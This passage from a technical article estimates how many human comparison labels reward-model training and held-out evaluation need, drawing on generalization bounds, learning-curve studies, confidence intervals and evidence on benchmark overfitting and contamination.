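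The theorem can't guarantee an error below 50%. If the features of both responses came from the prior, the responses would be interchangeable and the error would be at least 50%. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of K can lower the probability of an error by at most √(K/2). The average training error is therefore at least 50% − √(D/(2N)). The gap is larger than √(D/(2N)), so the average training error plus the gap always exceeds 50%.

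Another problem with the proof is that its prior and posterior are distributions over the features of individual texts, when in PAC-Bayes they should be distributions over whole models, and the theorem includes no penalty for the trained weights that produce those features. Liu and colleagues argue that their bound is tighter than one for an ordinary reward model, but they calculate neither. Separately from this argument, they tested their model on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, where it ordered 92.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 89.0% for an ordinary reward model. The labels came from GPT-4, not from people.

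### Stability and margins for linear rewards

Another family of bounds depends on how much the trained model changes when one training comparison is replaced. If the change is small, the model can't have fitted any single comparison very closely, so its training loss is close to its population loss. For a linear reward, suppose training minimises the average logistic loss plus λ times the squared distance of the weights from a starting point, and let R be the greatest distance between two responses' feature vectors. Averaged over training sets of n comparisons, the population loss then exceeds the training loss by at most 2R²/(λn).

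A large λ makes this gap small but keeps the weights from reaching their best values. If the best weights are at distance B from the start, the best choice of λ gives an average excess loss of at most 2√2 · RB/√n. With R = 1 and B = 2, reducing the excess to 0.00125, which limits lost accuracy to five points, takes about 20 million comparisons. The number of comparisons grows with the square of B, so a developer who starts from a good existing linear reward, at a distance of 0.2 from the best weights, would need about 200,000.

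That is the clearest benefit of a good starting point in any of these bounds, but it holds only under strict conditions. The accuracy figure assumes that some linear reward describes people's preferences exactly. The bound holds on average over training samples, so it gives no 95% guarantee for the sample at hand. Choosing the best λ requires knowing B. The argument also requires a convex training problem, which excludes LoRA and full fine-tuning.

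*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) gives a bound for linear rewards that depends on the length of the weight vector and the score margins required in training, but not on the number of features. With weights of length 2, R = 1 and margins of 1, the complexity and confidence terms total three percentage points at 50,000 comparisons. But the bound also includes the average training loss divided by ln 2. If people agree on each pair 75% of the time, even perfectly calibrated scores have a logistic loss of 0.56, so this term is 81% before margins increase it. The paper presents the bound as intuition because its training method violates the assumptions.

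### Bounds computed for language models

Lotfi and colleagues computed the first non-vacuous bounds for language-model pretraining, for models with up to about 800 million parameters. They treated each document as one data point and restricted the models' updates to a random low-dimensional subspace of the LoRA parameters. With LoRA alone, the bounds on the next-token error rate were vacuous. Because their loss was unbounded, they mixed each prediction with a uniform one to bound it. The same method would work for reward models, where mixing 90% of the predicted preference with 10% of a coin flip keeps the logistic loss below 3.

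*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) reports that keeping those models' descriptions short made their text ungrammatical. It counts tokens instead of documents, using a theorem for dependent data, and obtains non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B. At two bits per weight, that model takes 140 billion bits to describe, but the dataset had 1.2 trillion tokens, so the square-root term is about 0.2 times the range of the loss. With 50,000 comparisons, it would be almost 1,000 times the range. The bound also covers only new next tokens in contexts from the training data, not new contexts.

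*The Deterministic Horizon* also reports non-vacuous per-token bounds for LoRA updates. These bounds don't carry over to reward models, because a comparison may contain a thousand tokens but has only one label.

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (July 2026) bounded the accuracy of language models trained on problems whose answers a program can check. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with ordinary LoRA, then trained a much smaller update to imitate the result. The small update has 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five values, and takes 3,426 to 7,987 bits depending on the subject. It kept 84–97% of the larger update's accuracy. Across the four subjects, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy of the model with the small update.

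Each subject had at least 438,908 problems. With 50,000 comparisons, updates of the same length would have a gap of 15 to 24 points, and reducing the gap to ten points would take 120,000 to 280,000 comparisons.

A held-out test would have given a tighter result from the same data. Each training run had 200 steps of 64 problems, so it used at most 12,800 different problems. Testing the finished model on 4,096 unused problems would show, with 95% confidence and no compression, that its true accuracy is at most about two percentage points below its measured accuracy.

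### The nearest case to a reward model

Lamb and colleagues adapted five existing safety judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to four benchmarks. These models judge whether a response is safe, based on human or expert labels, so they are closely related to reward models. The most compact update trains as little as one number per layer and uses a single scale for all layers. Llama Guard 3 has 32 layers, so at two bits per number, the numbers take 64 bits and the scale takes another 16.

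The results for the largest Qwen3Guard model are typical. "Certified error" is the upper limit at 95% confidence, computed from the training data alone.

| Benchmark | Training examples | Compact update: held-out error | Compact update: certified error | Ordinary LoRA: held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 15.8% | 36.0% | 9.7% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 14.3% | 26.5% | 10.7% |
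| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 15.1% | 17.8% | 11.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.2% | 16.9% | 14.1% |

The certified error for ordinary LoRA was 100% in every case, even with 300,000 examples, because the BeaverTails updates took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. Across all models and benchmarks, the length of the update predicted how tight the bound was better than the size of the base model did.

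The compact updates needed for the certificate make more mistakes than ordinary LoRA, and a held-out test of LoRA again gives a tighter bound. The LoRA model misclassified 14.1% of 33,396 held-out BeaverTails responses. Allowing for a choice among six configurations, Hoeffding's inequality puts its true error below about 15%, compared with 16.9% for the certified model. Even the 196 held-out examples in Egida give a limit of 21% for LoRA, against 36% for the compact update. Lamb and colleagues' method doesn't require setting data aside, but in these cases that advantage doesn't make up for the looser bound.

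Nobody seems to have published a non-vacuous bound of this kind for a reward model trained on human comparisons. One obstacle is that a conventional reward model starts with a new final layer, and pretraining gives no information about that layer's weights. If the layer has 4,096 weights, describing it takes 4,096 bits even when training chooses only their signs, and the bound then allows a gap of 17 percentage points at 50,000 comparisons.

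Adjusting an existing reward model would avoid this. An 80-bit update like the one for Llama Guard would have a gap of about three points on the 40,476 comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference, provided that the existing model had not already been trained on them. It is unclear whether 80 bits could improve a reward model enough to be worthwhile. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (David, Caillon and Allauzen, 2026) measured how far LoRA updates can shrink while keeping 90% of their benefit. The number of bits needed depended on both the base model and the data, and the datasets that needed the most bits on one base model did not always need the most on another. The size of the weight changes was a poor guide to how many bits were needed. On Mistral-7B, at about one bit per number, simple rounding kept 86% of the benefit, while a method that reproduced the weights more accurately kept 3%. A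 developer would therefore have to find the shortest useful update by trial and error, and the code length would have to include the extra bits needed to account for that search.

Developers can also adapt a generative reward model by changing its instructions. With a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, each prompt token takes 17 bits, so the ten-point budget at 50,000 comparisons covers an instruction of about 80 tokens, however developers use the data to choose it. An instruction written before anyone looks at the comparisons uses none of this budget. Readable instructions take fewer bits under a prior that favours ordinary prose over random strings. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) uses more informative priors to get non-vacuous bounds for optimised prompts when labels are scarce.

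## How accuracy grows with the number of labels in practice

No theorem gives a usable size for the training set, so developers estimate it by training the reward model on increasing numbers of comparisons, plotting the held-out error and extending the curve. In the best-known study with human labels, each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. Developers can use the curve to judge whether the next doubling is worth buying, but their estimate of the number of labels needed to reach a distant target can easily be wrong by a factor of five. The choice of labelers and pairs often matters more than the number of labels.

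### Measuring and extrapolating a learning curve

A developer first holds out a set of comparisons, keeping all comparisons of the same prompt on one side of the split, and uses this set for every run. The developer then shuffles the remaining comparisons and trains one reward model on the first 2,500, another on the first 5,000, another on the first 10,000, and so on. Because each subset contains the smaller ones, differences in accuracy between neighbouring sizes depend less on which comparisons were drawn. Repeating the runs with other random orders shows how much accuracy still varies with the draw.

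Every run should start from the same base model, but the learning rate and similar settings need tuning at each subset size, on data outside the held-out set. Using settings that suit only the largest subset understates the accuracy achievable with smaller ones, which makes the curve look too steep.

The usual formula for the curve is a power law with a floor:

held-out error = F + A · n^(−b).

F is the error that would remain with unlimited labels, and b determines how fast the rest shrinks as labels are added. Halving the error above F takes about 5.7 times as many labels if b = 0.4 and 16 times as many if b = 0.25.

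The measurements in the following table are invented. The two curves, in percent, are 24 + 12 · (2,500/n)^0.4 and 20 + 15.8 · (2,500/n)^0.25.

| Training comparisons | Held-out error (invented) | Curve with a floor of 24% | Curve with a floor of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 35.9% | 36.0% | 35.8% |
| 5,000 | 33.2% | 33.1% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 31.0% | 30.9% | 31.2% |
| 20,000 | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.4% |
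| 40,000 | 27.9% | 28.0% | 27.9% |
| 80,000 | not measured | 27.0% | 26.6% |

Both curves stay within 0.2 points of every measurement. With 5,000 held-out comparisons, an error of 28% has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so these data are too noisy to show which curve is right. Reaching an error of 25% would take about 250,000 comparisons under the curve with the lower floor and about 1.25 million under the other, a difference of about $1 million at a dollar per label. Reaching 24% would take about 610,000 comparisons under the curve with the lower floor and is impossible under the other.

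The developer should report that whole range. Refitting the curve to resampled held-out comparisons and to other random orders gives an interval for only one formula, so trying several is worthwhile. The developer can also fit the curve without the largest subset and check how well it predicts the accuracy at that size. Short extrapolations are safer. For 80,000 comparisons, the two curves predict improvements of 0.9 and 1.3 points, which may be close enough to decide whether to buy another 40,000 labels.

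Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found the same ambiguity with much more data. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its labels. They measured the quality of the best responses that each small model could pick out, as scored by the large one, rather than held-out error. For models with 0.6 billion parameters, a curve in √(ln n) explained 99.2% of the variation and a curve in ln n explained 99.0%. If both curves pass through the same values at 600 and 300,000 labels, a further improvement half as large as the one between those points would take a total of 14.7 million labels on the √(ln n) curve and 6.7 million on the ln n curve. The advantage of the √(ln n) curve was clearer for larger models.

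A pilot study can also be too small to show whether more labels would help. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on labels from a 6-billion-parameter reward model. Below about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. A developer who stopped at 1,500 labels would have seen an almost flat curve and might have given up. A single pass over four times as many comparisons also gave much better results than four passes over the same data, which did no better than one.

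The curve is not always smooth, either. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models on up to 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The training loss of their 72-billion-parameter model fell steadily until about 12.6 million pairs, then dropped suddenly, which no curve fitted to the earlier data would have predicted.

### Results with human and machine labels

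In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by 1.1 points, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8. If the trend for data continued, going from 64,000 comparisons to a million would add 4.4 points. It probably wouldn't continue for long, because disagreement among annotators limits the accuracy any model can reach. With all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter model was already approaching the accuracy of a single person.

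Counting the possible 16-bit settings of a model with 13 billion parameters implies that it needs about 29 trillion labels at a tolerance of five points. That is 450 million times as many as Stiennon and colleagues had.

The gap makes the theorems a poor guide to how many labels a good reward model needs, but it doesn't make them wrong. They concern training error, whereas the experiment measured held-out error on one kind of human judgement. A good learning curve also doesn't guarantee similar accuracy for other prompts, other annotators or another base model.

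Sun and colleagues varied the number and quality of labels by using an open reward model to label between 5,000 and 40,000 pairs and simulating annotator mistakes. They trained Bradley-Terry models and ordinary classifiers on these labels, then measured how good a response each model could pick out of 500. The classifiers improved more consistently as labels were added and were less affected by frequent mistakes, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The benefit of more labels therefore depends partly on the training objective.

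The training method can matter far more than the number of labels. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a 4-billion-parameter generative reward model to judge stories on about 21,800 machine-labeled pairs. Before training, the model agreed with 60.0% of held-out labels. Three training methods raised this to 60.7%, 64.7% and 83.2%, so a developer who tried only the weakest would have concluded that the labels barely helped.

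Some generative reward models seem to need few labels. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a judge that compares responses using written criteria. Its accuracy rose between 1,000 and 3,000 training examples, then stayed flat up to 20,000. The model that generates the criteria scored 85.6 with 1,000 examples and 86.0 with 12,000. These are benchmark scores for one system, and the base model may already have had most of the abilities the benchmarks test.

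### Curves that flatten

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) gives a typical example of a curve that levels off. A model with 125 million parameters was trained on 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of a preference dataset. Its average agreement with human labels was 60.4%, 63.1%, 64.8%, 65.6% and 64.9%, respectively. The final drop may be due to chance, but the gains had clearly shrunk.

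When the error stops falling as labels are added, the cause may be noisy labels, which limit how low the error can go, or a model too small to learn more. Training a larger base model on the same subsets helps to distinguish the two. If the larger model reaches a lower error, label noise did not cause the smaller model's plateau. If it levels off at the same error, noise is a more likely explanation, though both models may also be making the same mistakes for another reason.

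The plateau may also exist on only some tests. Wang, Lin and colleagues took their labels from votes, treating the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They then tested models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on three kinds of comparison:

- **Deliberately flawed responses**, such as answers with inserted factual errors. The loss fell as a power law in the number of training pairs for all three models.
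- **Questions with checkable answers**, such as mathematics and code. The largest model improved throughout. The middle one improved on some tests and got worse on others, and the smallest didn't improve on any.
- **Human or AI preferences**. More training pairs didn't reduce the loss for any of the models, and on some tests it rose.

More human labels may still help predict human preferences despite the third result, because the models learned from forum votes but were tested on other people's judgements of AI responses. On held-out StackExchange pairs, accuracy kept improving. Wang, Lin and colleagues suspected that style explained the difference, because their models relied less on length and formatting as training went on, while some test judgements favoured longer answers. After adjusting for style, the largest model did better than the middle one on most of these tests, but more training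 data still didn't help.

Even on the original distribution, accuracy grew differently depending on whether the preferred answer was the longer or shorter one. When it was longer, accuracy was 82% very early in training and hardly changed after that. When it was shorter, accuracy started at 57% and rose slowly throughout. A developer who wants a reward model to recognise good short answers should plot accuracy for the second group separately.

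The number of training pairs at which a reward model appears to stop improving also depends on the test. Wang, Lin and colleagues had their reward models pick the best of 256 responses and scored the picks on two benchmarks with AI judges. The largest model did best on one benchmark after 600,000 training pairs and kept improving on the other until 10 million. Scores on direct tests of the reward model levelled off at around 3 million.

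They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on three public datasets of very different sizes. The scores below are accuracies, adjusted for style.

| Training data | Comparisons | Human votes on chatbot answers | Mathematics | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | about 7,000 | 63.3% | 70.7% | 72.7% |
| UltraFeedback | about 100,000 | 63.2% | 72.1% | 69.7% |
| RLHFlow | about 800,000 | 66.2% | 76.6% | 62.9% |

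With over 100 times as many comparisons, accuracy rose by three points on human votes and six on mathematics, and fell by ten on harmlessness. A developer can't combine results from different datasets like these into one learning curve, because the datasets differ in content and in who labelled them. Trained people labelled HelpSteer2, while GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback.

A reward model trained first on StackExchange votes and then on the 7,000 HelpSteer2 comparisons reached 76.0% accuracy on mathematics, almost as high as a model trained on the 800,000 comparisons without the StackExchange votes. A developer with few labels of their own may therefore gain more from starting with a better model than from ordering more labels.

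### Better labels or more labels

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that quality can outweigh quantity. The team gathered 40 million preference pairs, most containing machine-written text, from public sources. People verified fewer than 500,000 of the pairs, and language models guided by those human judgements checked or filtered the rest.

In an experiment with an earlier collection of 16 million preference pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the starting set brought almost no improvement, while adding checked pairs brought steady gains. About 290,000 checked pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best previous open model, which had 70 billion parameters, on the average of six benchmarks. A model trained on all the popular public datasets together scored 68.9 on average, compared with 69.4 for the best single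 dataset and 68.2 for HelpSteer3 alone.

The score also depended on how carefully people checked the labels. The starting model scored 71.0. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the score to 71.4. Labels checked with a description of what a good answer should contain raised it to 72.1, and those checked with search engines, AI assistants and a full set of rules raised it to 74.2. Before anyone checked them, the three groups of pairs gave scores up to 0.6 points apart, so the smallest gain could be chance, but the largest probably isn't.

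A separate reward model can also flag doubtful labels. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used one to score the pairs in UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, and it gave the rejected response the higher score in a noticeable number of cases. The reward model makes mistakes too, so these labels are not necessarily wrong, but a developer can check them first.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the source of the labels, even when their number is the same. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. On RewardBench, a common test of reward models, the model scored 84.4% with votes from StackExchange, 77.0% with votes from Reddit and 69.0% with votes from Quora. At the rate of improvement in the summarisation study, gaining 15 points, roughly the gap between Quora and StackExchange, would take almost 14 doublings of the data.

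The choice of pairs also affects accuracy. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares several ways of choosing two responses to each prompt, with a language model as the judge. On RewardBench 2, a harder version of RewardBench, random pairs raised the base model's score by 27.8 points, while pairs whose responses were likely to differ widely in quality raised it by 33.9. Always pairing a response from a small model with one from a large model raised it by only 10.0, probably because the pairs were too alike. About 40,000 well-chosen pairs matched the full original dataset.

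Other methods change the structure of the comparisons. Sun and colleagues got better reward models from 40,000 labels by comparing responses to different prompts with each other. This helped most when the responses to each prompt were about equally good. *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) generated responses that branch off from shared openings, and its method won 65% of contests against the alternatives across three language tasks. *RightDiff* uses only 55,000 of its 109,000 pairs. The model judged the last 5,000 of these correctly in two to six of eight attempts, so training on them could still improve it.

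Liu, Zeng and colleagues put the cost of careful human labels at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, and their team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 a week. At that pace, 100,000 labels would take 33 to 50 weeks. The researchers suggest stopping when another million checked pairs adds less than about 0.3 points to the benchmark average. That rule suits cheap machine labels, but a million human labels at $0.50 each would cost $500,000.

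A developer who buys human labels needs to decide in smaller steps. In the invented example, the next 40,000 labels would cost $20,000 at that price and reduce the error by about one point. The developer could first spend $2,000 on new labels and another $2,000 on rechecking old ones, train several models on each version of the dataset, and compare them on the same held-out set. The effect of such a small purchase may be hard to detect, but a large difference would show whether to spend the rest of the money on new labels or on rechecking.

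## How many labels a held-out set needs

A held-out set of 738 comparisons is enough to measure a finished reward model's error to within five percentage points at 95% confidence, however large the network is. Measuring it to within one point takes 18,445 comparisons, or about 8,000 if the model is right 70% of the time. Deciding which of two similar models is better can take only a few hundred labels, because only the pairs they order differently matter. These figures apply only if nobody used the held-out set to choose the model. Developers often use it that way, and then they need a larger set or a second one.

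### Why network size drops out

A guarantee about training error has to cover every model that training might have produced, which is why the estimate for an 8-billion-parameter transformer came to about 10¹⁷ labels. The developer looks at a held-out set only after the model is fixed, so, as Sutherland points out, only the sample is random. Each held-out comparison is then like a coin toss that comes up "wrong" with a probability equal to the population error. The size of the network may affect that probability, but not the number of comparisons needed to estimate it.

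By Hoeffding's inequality, the held-out error is within ε of the population error with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of comparisons. Raising the confidence level adds far fewer. At a tolerance of five points, going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the number from 738 to 1,060. A developer who only wants to rule out a true error more than five points above the measured one needs 600 comparisons at 95% confidence.

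Hoeffding's inequality holds for every error rate and sample size, so it requires more labels than the normal approximation, which treats the held-out error as following a bell curve. At 95% confidence, the approximation gives m = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / ε², where p is the model's accuracy.

| Tolerance | Hoeffding, any model | Normal approximation, 70% accuracy | Normal approximation, 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
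| ±5 points | 738 | 323 | 139 |
| ±2 points | 4,612 | 2,017 | 865 |
| ±1 point | 18,445 | 8,068 | 3,458 |

A developer who has no idea of the accuracy beforehand can assume 50%, the worst case, which requires 385 comparisons to measure it within ±5 points and 9,604 within ±1.

The normal approximation is unreliable when the model makes very few errors or the test set is small. Suppose a reward model orders all 50 safety-related pairs in a held-out set correctly. The approximation gives an error of 0% with no uncertainty, while Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 19%. An exact Clopper–Pearson interval is calculated directly from the binomial probabilities. It contains every population error for which the probability of at least as many errors as observed and the probability of at most as many are both above 2.5%. For no errors in 50 pairs, it runs from 0% to 7.1%.

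With 30 errors in 100 pairs, the exact interval is 21.2% to 40.0% and the normal approximation gives 21.0% to 39.0%, so the choice hardly matters. The exact interval is still the better default for reporting a result, especially on small subsets of the data, since any statistics package can compute it. The simpler formulas are useful for deciding how many labels to buy.

### Comparing two reward models

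Suppose a developer tests two reward models on the same 2,000 pairs. Model A orders 1,440 of them correctly (72%) and model B 1,400 (70%). If the developer had instead tested each model on a separate set of 2,000 pairs, two equally good models would differ in accuracy by at least two percentage points about 16% of the time.

But the models were tested on the same pairs, and a pair that both get right or both get wrong gives no information about which is better. Suppose they disagree on 200 pairs, and A is right on 120 of these and B on 80. If the models were equally accurate, each would be equally likely to be right when they disagree. McNemar's test therefore compares the split with 200 tosses of a fair coin, which come out at least this uneven about 0.6% of the time, so the split is strong evidence that A is better. If the models had disagreed on 600 pairs, with A right on 320 and B on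 280, the gap in accuracy would still be two points, but chance would produce a gap at least that large about 11% of the time.

The test needs labels only for the pairs that the two reward models order differently, because when they order a pair the same way, they are either both right or both wrong. A developer can therefore run both models on 2,000 unlabelled pairs and, if they disagree on 200, pay people to label only those 200. This measures the difference in accuracy as precisely as labelling all 2,000 would, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of either model.

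If the models disagree on a share q of pairs and their true accuracies differ by Δ, the developer needs about 7.85q/Δ² pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With q = 10%, detecting a two-point difference takes about 2,000 pairs. Detecting a one-point difference takes about 7,900, but only the roughly 790 on which the models disagree need labels.

McNemar's test compares two trained models. It doesn't establish whether one dataset or training method is better than another, because two training runs on the same labels can also produce models with different accuracies.

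### When the held-out set helps to choose the model

Suppose a developer saves 100 checkpoints during training, tests them all on the held-out set and keeps the best. The winner may be a good model, but its score probably also benefited from luck. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech illustrate this with two models with the same true error. If each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, the lower estimate is too low 75% of the time.

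The bias grows with the number of candidates. If 100 unrelated models all had a population error of 30%, the best would appear to have an error of about 26% on 738 comparisons. The bias would be smaller for checkpoints from a single run, because they make many of the same mistakes.

For k candidates fixed before anyone looks at the held-out set, the union bound replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(2k/δ). Measuring 100 checkpoints to within five points each therefore takes 1,659 comparisons instead of 738. The checkpoint with the lowest held-out error is then at most ten points worse than the best of the hundred, since both measurements could be off by five points in opposite directions.

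It is usually simpler to choose a model on one set, the validation set, and measure it on another, the test set. The test set needs only 738 comparisons because the model is fixed before the developer uses that set. A small validation set doesn't bias the test measurement, but it may lead the developer to pick a worse model.

In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), Schneider, Bischl and Feurer measured how often that happens by reanalysing several large collections of tuning runs, in which an algorithm tries many training settings and keeps whichever does best on validation data. Among runs where tuning noticeably improved the test score at some point, about 60% ended with settings that did as well on test data as any that had led earlier, and about 10% ended with settings worse than those they started with. The risk was greater with small datasets, so a developer with a few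 hundred validation comparisons has more reason to worry than one with several thousand.

### Repeated use

The correction for k candidates fails if earlier results influence later candidates. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that once a team modifies its model in response to a held-out score, which statisticians call adaptive use, the model depends on the held-out data.

Reusing a held-out set to build a classifier can greatly inflate its measured accuracy, even when the set is large. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random yes/no label. No classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data. Following a common practice, they kept the features that correlated with the label in the same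 direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a simple classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out set was over 63%. Hoeffding's inequality would have given a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points for a classifier fixed in advance.

Seeing only overall scores can cause the same problem. Suppose someone uses a held-out set of 738 comparisons to score 100 rules that order pairs at random, then reverses every rule that scores below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 100. The vote will have a held-out accuracy of about 62% and a true accuracy of 50%. More generally, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019), the worst measurement error grows like √(ln k / m) for k models fixed beforehand, but can grow like √(k / m) when the models are chosen adaptively.

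Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout to limit what developers learn from the held-out set. If a model's training and held-out accuracy differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, the algorithm reports the training accuracy. Otherwise it reports the held-out accuracy with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy reports, it stops reporting results. In the experiment with random labels, it prevented the false 63% accuracy.

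In this form, Thresholdout is a poor fit for large reward models. A network that has memorised its training pairs always has a large gap between training and held-out accuracy, so each test would use up some of the budget. A separate validation set could replace the training set, but the proven guarantee would still require too many labels. With the constants in the theorem, measuring 100 models to within five points takes about 5.5 million held-out comparisons, even with a budget of one. Collecting a fresh set of 1,659 comparisons for each model would take 165,900 in total. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiment than the proof requires.

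Telling the developer less about each result reduces the number of labels needed. Dwork and colleagues show that adaptive use is safe if the answers can be written in few enough bits, because the developer's next model can depend on the held-out set only through the answers so far. Suppose a developer tests 20 models in turn and learns only whether each one beat the previous best by two points. Across all possible sequences of answers, the developer could test at most 2²⁰ different models, and putting k = 2²⁰ into the formula gives 3,511 comparisons for ±5 points. If the developer sees each accuracy rounded to a whole percentage, the number rises to about 18,300. With exact accuracies it is about 41,000, which is more than 20 fresh sets would need in total.

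### What happened to heavily used test sets

Researchers have tested thousands of image classifiers on the same few datasets, so the classifiers should seriously overfit those datasets if ordinary use resembles the worst case. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one.

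Overfitting to the old test sets probably wasn't the cause. Later models had more opportunity to adapt to those sets, so overfitting should have made them lose more accuracy on the new ones. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and each point gained on the old set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. This is worrying for a developer because building a new test set by the same procedure can change accuracy by ten points, several times the margin of error of a decent held-out set.

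Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues avoided that complication in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). They studied 120 Kaggle competitions, where contestants see their scores on one part of the test set and the final ranking uses another part. In most competitions, the two parts were random portions of the same data. The researchers found little overfitting, typically under one percentage point even among the best submissions. The exceptions mostly had very small test sets or splits that weren't random.

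One explanation is that successive models are much alike. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues that if a new model makes nearly the same mistakes as the last one, testing it adds little chance of a high score by luck. Developers also don't normally combine test results the way the majority-vote attack does.

But the image results may be too reassuring for preference data. Feldman and colleagues show that the number of tests needed to overfit by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of possible labels. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and their best attack on it gained only about three points from 5,000 tests. A preference label has only two possible values, which makes a held-out set easiest to overfit. The Kaggle results are more relevant because some of those competitions also had two classes, such as cats and dogs.

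### Reward-model benchmarks as test sets

Public benchmarks let developers compare reward models without buying labels, and some are large enough to make sampling error small. PPE Preference, which Liu and colleagues used, has about 16,000 human-labelled pairs, giving a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points at 70% accuracy. But anyone can test on these benchmarks repeatedly, and they may end up in training data.

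Wang and colleagues consider RewardBench no longer relevant for the strongest models because their scores are so high that further gains might only reflect overfitting to the benchmark. GPT-4 also chose the preferred response for some of the harder prompts, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's judgements.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original, but it is harder by design, so the drop isn't good evidence of overfitting. On most of the new benchmark, a model must pick the one correct response out of four instead of two. A model that orders 90% of pairs correctly would do this 73% of the time if its three comparisons were independent, so the new format alone could explain most of the drop.

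A more suggestive result is that scores on the two benchmarks correlated less closely for other developers' models than for models that Malik and colleagues trained. They see this as a possible sign that other developers had tuned their models to the first version. But many leading models already scored near the top of the first version, which also weakens a correlation. A cleaner test, modeled on Recht and colleagues' work, would be to collect new pairs by the original RewardBench procedure and retest the old models on them.

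RewardBench 2 also has less precision than its size suggests. It gives six domains equal weight, although one has only 160 prompts and another 102. In Malik and colleagues' results, the best model scores 84.1% and the next 82.1%. If we treat every domain score as an ordinary accuracy, the margin of error on the top score is about 2.1 points, and the two small domains contribute about two thirds of the variance. Looking at the prompts on which the two models disagree would help in choosing between them.

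Reporting separate scores for each domain may make overfitting easier. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (September 2026), Allouah and Duchi prove that the test-set size needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria, up to a limit. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with up to 32,768 submissions, then combined the submissions that had done well. Each submission answered every prompt with one of two existing models, chosen at random. When they saw only new records in the overall score, the combined system falsely took first place in 49% of trials on average. This rose to 95% when they saw all the task scores of any submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task. The combined system never came first on fresh data. These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same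 overfitting.

Contamination, where the training data includes test pairs, can also raise a model's score, even if its developer tests it only once. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes this as a concern for many reward-model benchmarks, including RewardBench and RM-Bench. Lambert explains that developers look for it by searching the training data for word sequences that also occur in the test prompts. Near-copies, such as a mathematics problem with different numbers, are harder to catch.

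Newer benchmarks reduce the risk for a while. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses only benchmarks released no more than a month before its base model. This precaution helps less if a new benchmark reuses old prompts, as Malik and colleagues found many do. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that even unpublished questions can enter training data after a benchmark's release.

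The evidence therefore supports using public benchmarks to shortlist reward models, but not to certify an error rate. For that, a developer needs private comparisons from the intended use. About 2,000 are enough to estimate an accuracy of 70% to within ±2 points.

### Dividing labels between training and testing

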